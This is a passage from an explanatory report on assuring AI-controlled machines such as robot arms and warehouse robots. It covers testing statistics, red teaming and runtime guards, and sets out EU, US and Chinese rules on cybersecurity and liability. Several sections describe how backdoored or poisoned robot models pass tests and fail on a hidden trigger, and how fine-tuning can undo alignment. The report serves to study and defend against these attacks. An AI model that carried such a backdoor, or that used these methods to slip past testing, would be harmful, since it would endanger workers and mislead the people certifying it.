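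AMLAS requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. Other teams have used it for a wildfire detector and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The method mainly suits models trained on labelled examples, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts its six stages to models that learn from rewards. Paterson and colleagues largely exclude generative models, such as large language models, so a company applying AMLAS to a vision-language-action model would have to work out much of the method for itself.

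### Confidence in the model or in its guards

AMLAS gathers evidence mostly about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call this general approach the trustworthiness perspective, which also includes careful training, internal guardrails and automated testing. They favour the dependability perspective, which allows for the possibility that the model may fail and bases confidence in the system mostly on the guards around it. Runtime assurance, with its simple backup controller, follows the same reasoning.

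One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a permitted area. An AI model flies it, but a conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position and takes over if it leaves the area. The claim that the aircraft will stay inside therefore needs almost no evidence about the model. The same is true of the first requirement for the welding cell, because the arm must stop regardless of what the model commands.

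The approach becomes much harder when the guard has to recognise objects itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown or other object, so it never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on those classifications would have failed too. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to assure that such perception is accurate, so they accept that some systems need evidence about both the model and its guards. Using several different perception systems helps, but nobody can show in advance that they won't all fail on the same unusual scene.

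Sometimes a company can change the machine's job instead. A driverless shuttle on its own track does not need to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles the way a shuttle on a public street does.

The dependability approach helps against attackers because a backdoor can invalidate the evidence about a model without changing any of its test results, but doesn't affect the evidence about a separate stopping circuit. This holds only if the attacker can't reach the circuit, and on the MiR100 an attacker could. A guard also responds only to what it measures, so one that measures distance can't tell bleach from water. A company that makes welding arms can therefore rely mainly on guards, while one that makes household robots needs much more evidence about the model.

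### What a thousand trials can show

Suppose the integrator inserts the dummy hand 1,000 times and the arm stops in time every time. If the trials are independent, the same calculation as for injury investigations gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, an operator who makes 500 exchanges a shift would face one or two failures per shift on average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, or 17 months of continuous testing at 15 seconds per trial.

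Testing alone cannot establish how rare the rarest failures are. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. Aircraft makers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 115,000 years.

Engineers need less testing when they know how the machine works. If they have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults, n hours of successful tests can support a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. For example, 10,000 hours of tests could justify 100,000 hours of operation across a small first fleet. That fleet's operating experience then supports a larger one. Koopman has criticised this procedure where it relies on tests and experience alone. Even with good prior evidence, the first users accept more risk than later ones.

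All these calculations assume that future inputs will resemble those in the test, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Suppose a backdoor has a trigger that appears by chance once in a billion trials. Testers running 1,000 trials would have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. An attacker who knows the trigger could make the model fail every time, even if its failure rate in ordinary use is far below 0.3%.

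Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, searches for dangerous inputs instead of sampling ordinary ones, so it can find faults that random trials would almost never reach. Burbano and colleagues' search for effective signs found many that worked where plain orders had failed. But a search does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate. A team that finds 12 faults in one week and none in the next may have found them all or run out of ideas.

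### Do safety claims rest on more than practice?

The political scientists Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that alignment and red teaming have made claims about AI safety acceptable without being able to guarantee that those claims are true. They use "alignment" to mean training a language model to follow human preferences, and "red teaming" to mean looking for the gaps that this training leaves.

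Alignment could guarantee safety only if it removed every unsafe capability. The people who rate a model's answers make mistakes and disagree, and the model may learn the wrong thing from their ratings. General-purpose models can also do far too many things for anyone to rate them all. Testing cannot guarantee safety either, because the number of cases grows too fast. Spelda and Stritecky take this point from an argument about ordinary software: a program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing is even less reliable for poisoned models, which can misbehave after release however well they did in tests.

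If the tools can't support the claims, people must accept them for some other reason. Spelda and Stritecky point to companies' routines of announcing research programmes, running red teams and publishing commitments, which reassure the public and regulators. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor's administration rescinded in January 2025, relied on red teaming to find harmful capabilities.

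The technical half of the argument is sound. Backdoored robot models such as Bühler and Schutera's support it, because they behave normally until the trigger appears. The explanation of why people accept the claims is less well supported, since it rests on company statements and policy documents, with no measurement of what persuaded regulators or anyone else. The lack of a guarantee also isn't unique to AI, as tests alone could not guarantee an aircraft's safety.

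Defenders of testing can reply that imperfect tests still find faults that developers can remove. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model of a fleet whose owners investigate failures and repair the faults behind them. Under plausible assumptions, safety in the model improved significantly in the long run, even though the fleet kept operating after a fault was discovered and some repairs were imperfect.

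Finding and removing some of a machine's faults protects better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose a robot has 20 faults, each of which causes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 jobs. If testers remove 15 of them, the accident rate falls from 20 to 5 per 10,000 jobs. But an attacker needs only one of the remaining five and can trigger it repeatedly. Testing makes a usable fault harder to find, perhaps much harder, but it doesn't reduce the success rate of an attacker who already knows one of those that remain. A company should therefore report what its testers tried, how long they had and what access they were given, and should not call the model "safe" on the basis of a red-team exercise.

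Spelda and Stritecky want developers to use more small, specialised models, because a narrow set of tasks is easier to test. That suits a welding arm, which has few tasks to perform. Small models can still be poisoned, however, as Bühler and Schutera's was. Spelda and Stritecky also prefer models with published training data, so that outsiders can check whether a test was new to the model. Publishing the weights carries a risk, since other researchers found that fewer than 100 training examples could undo a model's alignment.

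### Simulators and outside testers

A simulator can run trials that would be too slow or dangerous with a real robot arm. If 1,000 copies each ran 100 times faster than real time, they could complete three billion 15-second trials in about five days. That would give a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs on average once in a billion trials, but only if the simulator can generate that trigger. Its developers are unlikely to have included an object or phrase they have never thought of.

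Simulation can also give misleading results about an attack. Guo and colleagues' State Backdoor clearly outperformed visible triggers on a real robot arm but not in simulation, so a company that tested only in simulation could have defended against the wrong attack.

Paterson and colleagues also suggest using simulation to check the requirements themselves. The team assumes that the sign detector meets its requirements exactly and watches what happens to the simulated car. If the car still runs through junctions, the requirements are too weak, and a perfect test result would prove little. For some properties, engineers can replace sampling with mathematical proof. They can prove, for example, that no amount of simulated fog below a certain level will change the model's answer for a given set of images. These proofs do not yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses.

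Independent testers are useful partly because developers can fool themselves. If test images end up in the training data, the model scores well for memorizing them, so AMLAS requires that verification be independent of development. Outsiders may also try things the developer would not, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

An outside team may still search too narrowly. Research that Spelda and Stritecky cite found that red teams often combined crowd workers, who tried the easiest faults, with experts mostly from universities and AI companies. Repeating the exercise with similar people may find only similar faults. For a robot, the testers should include someone who knows the machinery and someone who works beside it every day. They also need the exact version the company will install.

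### Repeating the case after each update

Strictly speaking, 1,000 successful trials are evidence only for the version tested, so the team must start the count again after a change unless it can show that the change could not affect the result. A separate guard saves a lot of retesting. If an update to the welding arm's model cannot affect the stopping circuit, the evidence for the first requirement still holds, and a short check may be enough. A change to the presence sensor or the controller requires the full test, which takes just over four hours at 15 seconds a trial. A company could manage that every month. The team must collect new evidence about the model itself whenever its weights change.

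Small technical changes also count as updates. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a compressed version of the model that stores its weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. AMLAS applies the same stage to every later update.

A case can also become outdated even when nobody has changed the machine. The disclosure of the LeRobot flaw in April 2026 would have invalidated any case that assumed intruders could not run code on the policy server. Operating companies therefore need someone who reads security warnings and knows which claims they affect. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes "dynamic" assurance cases, which people update as they monitor the most important measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre from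 pedestrians. Repeated violations, even without a collision, suggest that the car's sensors are dirty or that its safety case is wrong. A runtime monitor can record such violations while it protects the machine.

After hospitals began using an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its developers found through monitoring that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had missed this hazard during design, so they reconsidered their original hazard analysis.

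### Evidence that assurance reduces harm

That case shows that reassessment can find a hazard, but not how many patients it protected. Most evidence in this field has the same limit. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, other researchers found previously unrecognised hazards when they applied STPA to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice. Paterson and colleagues say published studies give some evidence that people can apply AMLAS in various industries, and they are still evaluating how well it works. None of these studies compares injuries with and without the method.

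Commercial aviation offers the best long-term safety record. Aircraft makers analyse designs in depth, authorities require prompt reports of incidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this record as a justification for the industry's methods. But all these practices operate together, so the record cannot show how much an assurance case contributes by itself. An aircraft's critical software is also far easier to understand than a neural network, and the record mostly concerns accidents.

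Researchers could test attacks on robots directly without injuring anyone. Several teams would prepare the same type of robot arm for work, some using a joint hazard and threat analysis and others using their usual methods. An outside red team, not knowing which method each team had used, would then count how often it could make each arm strike a dummy.

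## Laws, standards and certificates

The European Union (EU) is making several of the practices described so far compulsory, on different dates and for different machines. Others remain voluntary, including CISA's principles for AI in operational technology and the October 2026 guidance on test environments. None of the EU laws below requires an assurance case by name.

Three of these laws, all from the European Union, matter most for AI-controlled machines. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, sets safety requirements for machines. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The AI Act, also from 2024, applies its strictest rules to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed those rules and changed how they apply to machines.

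| Applies from | Law | Main duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Manufacturers, and some open-source organisations |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Protect control systems against corruption | Machine manufacturers |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | Make the AI accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | AI providers |
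| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | Design products securely and repair flaws | Manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Article 15, as above | AI providers |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation, AI additions | Requirements matching the AI Act's | Machine manufacturers |

### Protecting controls against corruption

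The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, and manufacturers cannot choose between the two. According to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV NORD, machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027 must meet the regulation, while any placed on the market earlier must meet the directive.

ISO's 2018 guidance treated sabotage as outside the scope of safety legislation. The EU's Machinery Regulation will change that within the EU by requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. Neither the machine nor its operators may change a safety function's limits in a way that could create a hazard. The robot in the warehouse example would fail these requirements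 because an update could shorten its scanner's protective zone. A robot that receives its stop command over Wi-Fi, as the Vision 60 does, would have to stay safe when the connection fails.

Machines must also keep a log of software interventions and safety software versions for five years. This would help an investigator find a tampered update, but it would not resolve every case. The log need not include each movement command, and the regulation provides for it only to prove conformity to national authorities.

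How much protection is "adequate" remains unclear. CECIMO, the European machine-tool makers' association, asked in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) for a delay until 11 December 2027, arguing that the relevant standards would arrive too late. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports manufacturers' estimates that compliance would cost over €1 million for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that manufacturers had known about the dangers of remote access since the 2006 directive and that those who had not prepared would not use extra time to do so.

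The July 2026 amendment did not change the date. In the autumn, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave it as 20 January 2027.

### Reporting and repairing flaws

The first duties under the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reported. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products sold before the Act's main rules apply.

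The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that open-source software stewards must also report, to the extent that they help develop a product. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it without the owner's permission. The Shark vacuum flaw would probably not have qualified, because the only known attacks were a researcher's tests on his own vacuums. The attacks on French supermarkets happened about a month after the reporting duty began, so a manufacturer that learned the attackers had exploited a flaw in its controllers would have had to report it within a day.

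From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to repair flaws without delay, list their software components and distribute updates securely. They must normally support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. They must also check components from other suppliers, including free software. If they know or have reason to believe that a product no longer meets the requirements, they must correct, withdraw or recall it. SharkNinja's 141-day wait would be hard to defend under these rules. But the Act does not oblige a robot's owner to install updates.

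It also excludes medical devices and road vehicles, which have their own rules, and equipment made exclusively for defence.

### Article 15 and its new dates

Article 15 of the AI Act deals most directly with attacks on models. High-risk systems must resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs.

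The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. A model used as a safety component in a waterworks must now comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in a medical device from 2 August 2028.

A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type before the deadline may also keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy a new diagnostic system in 2030 that never had to meet Article 15.

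The amendment stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That will be true once the new requirements apply, but until then machine manufacturers have no equivalent duty.

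### One robot sold on three dates

If the maker of the warehouse robot sells the same model in the EU for two years, three identical units in the same warehouse could be subject to different rules.

| Duty of the manufacturer | Sold March 2027 | Sold January 2028 | Sold September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect controls and safety settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report actively exploited flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
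| Secure the wireless connection | Yes, under radio equipment rules | Yes, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Repair flaws for a set support period | No | Normally at least five years | Normally at least five years |
| Take specific measures against poisoned training data | No | No | Probably, if the model is high-risk |

The radio rules end on 11 December 2027, according to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from the Chinese research institute CAICT. Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the Cyber Resilience Act covers everything those rules required.

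Before selling a robot, the manufacturer checks and documents that it meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most products, manufacturers may do the assessment themselves. But the Machinery Regulation requires an independent "notified body" to take part if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, industry groups complained that nobody had settled what "self-evolving behaviour" covers.

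The July amendment's definition of a safety component includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people. The manufacturer of the warehouse robot could argue that its model performs no safety function, because the model plans the route and a separate scanner is supposed to stop the robot. The amendment supports that argument by excluding AI meant solely to improve performance or convenience from the meaning of "safety function". However, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, realistic failure modes, and not just the stated purpose, can make such a component high-risk. A model that fails to recognise a crouching worker might qualify, although high-risk status also depends on whether the product needs an independent assessment.

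The laws overlap in some places. For example, an update server with a shared password would be a problem under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, and the manufacturer could use much of the same evidence for both.

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the Cyber Resilience Act may cover poisoned training data. The Machinery Regulation protects data that are critical to the machine's safety, but this wording fits a settings file on the robot better than a training demonstration that a contractor recorded two years earlier. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a dataset, or even a file of weights, is a component whose origin the manufacturer must check.

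Once someone found a backdoor, it would fit the Act's broad definition of a vulnerability, and the manufacturer would have to deal with it. The Act also requires a risk assessment that covers development, so an authority could argue that the manufacturer should have considered poisoning. Neither law specifies a test for poisoning. Until the AI additions apply, a buyer who wants provenance records for the training data should require them in the contract.

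### What the standards ask for

Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. If the European Commission has formally recognised a standard under an EU law, manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

ISO 10218:2025 applies to industrial robot arms. It covers the stopping limits and settings checks described earlier, and also security threats as far as they affect safety. The warehouse robot has no arm, so ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, suits it better.

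IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems. Under these standards, the company operating a system divides its network into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls every connection between them. In the warehouse, the scanner's settings would belong in a zone that the update server could not reach. The company chooses a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, and levels 3 and 4 against increasingly skilled and well-funded attackers. Other parts of the family cover how suppliers should develop products securely and handle reports of flaws.

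ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to analyse security threats to cars. Engineers list what an attacker could do, such as sending a false braking command, and rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible the attack is, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and combine the ratings into a risk value. AI agents reduce the expertise an attacker needs, so an old feasibility rating may be too low.

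In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity. An approval authority first examines how the manufacturer does this across development, production and use, including how it handles risks from suppliers. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report at least once a year.

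ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. It comes closest to covering poisoned data, because it requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it. Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check the components. Provenance records and hashes cannot show that the data are clean, however.

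### The United States and China

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars since July 2024 | Federal security guidance is voluntary, but manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects | The GB 44495-2024 standard has bound new types since January 2026 and will bind older ones from January 2028 |
| Medical devices | Device rules cover information security; Article 15 follows for high-risk AI | Since 2023, makers of connected devices must submit a component list and a plan for handling flaws | The regulator's 2022 guidance asks for security documents at registration |
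| Infrastructure | National laws under the NIS2 Directive require risk management and incident reports | The main power grid has binding standards; larger water utilities must assess their risks | Operators of critical systems must assess their security every year and report serious incidents within an hour |

The United States relies more on acting after someone finds a defect in a vehicle. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. The recall showed that regulators can treat a security flaw as a safety defect, but nobody had to approve the Jeep's security before it went on sale. The US is stricter with medical devices, since the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a connected device whose maker does not submit the required security plan.

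### Certificates and AI agents

Even a careful assessment describes a product at one moment. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents now make such assessments out of date almost at once. In his view, the Cyber Resilience Act depends on four unstated assumptions:

- finding flaws takes scarce, skilled people
- a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale
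- attacks are rare enough to notice
- repairs keep pace with discoveries

He thinks the Act can survive the loss of the first assumption, because manufacturers can repair the most dangerous flaws first and document their reasons. Losing the others undermines the certificate itself. An agent may find a way into an unchanged robot a week after its assessment, yet the Act calls for a new assessment only after a "substantial modification" of the product. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding advice in July 2026 on what that term means, but a new attack tool does not modify the robot.

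His main evidence on speed is a set of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 but first exploited two years later cannot be in the data yet, which makes the recent median too low. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Still, the share exploited on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%, and for those flaws even an immediate patch would have come too late.

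Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the CAI agents he cites and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System. He proposes that manufacturers keep their products certified by having agents test and defend them continuously, which would create demand for products like his company's. In evaluations of the Robot Immune System, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1 and from 75% to 8% on a robot lawnmower. An independent team should repeat these tests. He acknowledges that a defensive agent needs human supervision, costs money and gives attackers a new target.

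The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep updating their risk assessment and repairing flaws after a product is sold, throughout its support period. They must also keep later units of the same product in conformity, so a manufacturer with a certificate from January may not ignore a flaw discovered in March and ship the same software in April. Mayoral-Vilches recognises the support duties but expects attackers to outpace them.

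He may be right about patches for robots, since factories often have reason to delay them. But those delays make protections that don't depend on patches more valuable. One example is a hard-wired stop with no network connection, which a new agent cannot change remotely. The CE mark covers both the software and the stop, so a buyer should ask when the manufacturer last tested the software and which protections would still work if the software were compromised.

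### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and an older directive still covers earlier ones. Under the new rules, software counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

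Suppose the warehouse robot's maker knew that outsiders could alter the scanner's settings and never issued a fix. The worker with the broken ankle could claim against the maker even though an intruder made the change, because a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect. A CE mark would not protect the maker, nor would proof that the robot was safe when sold, if the danger came from a security update it failed to provide.

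If the maker had supplied an update and the warehouse had ignored it, the maker would have a stronger defence. The worker might then have to claim from the employer or its accident insurance, depending on national law. An integrator that substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control can be liable as a manufacturer. A commercial supplier of a defective model can share liability, but volunteers who publish free software outside a business are exempt. The robot maker remains responsible for any defect that such software introduces into its product.

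The Cyber Resilience Act provides that reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability. But if the manufacturer reports a flaw and then does not fix it, its own records could help an injured person show how long it had known about it.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. An injured person can usually argue that a product was defective or that its maker was negligent, and evidence that the maker knew of the flaw strengthens the negligence claim. The attacker is also liable almost everywhere, but an injured person can rarely collect from an attacker the police have not identified.
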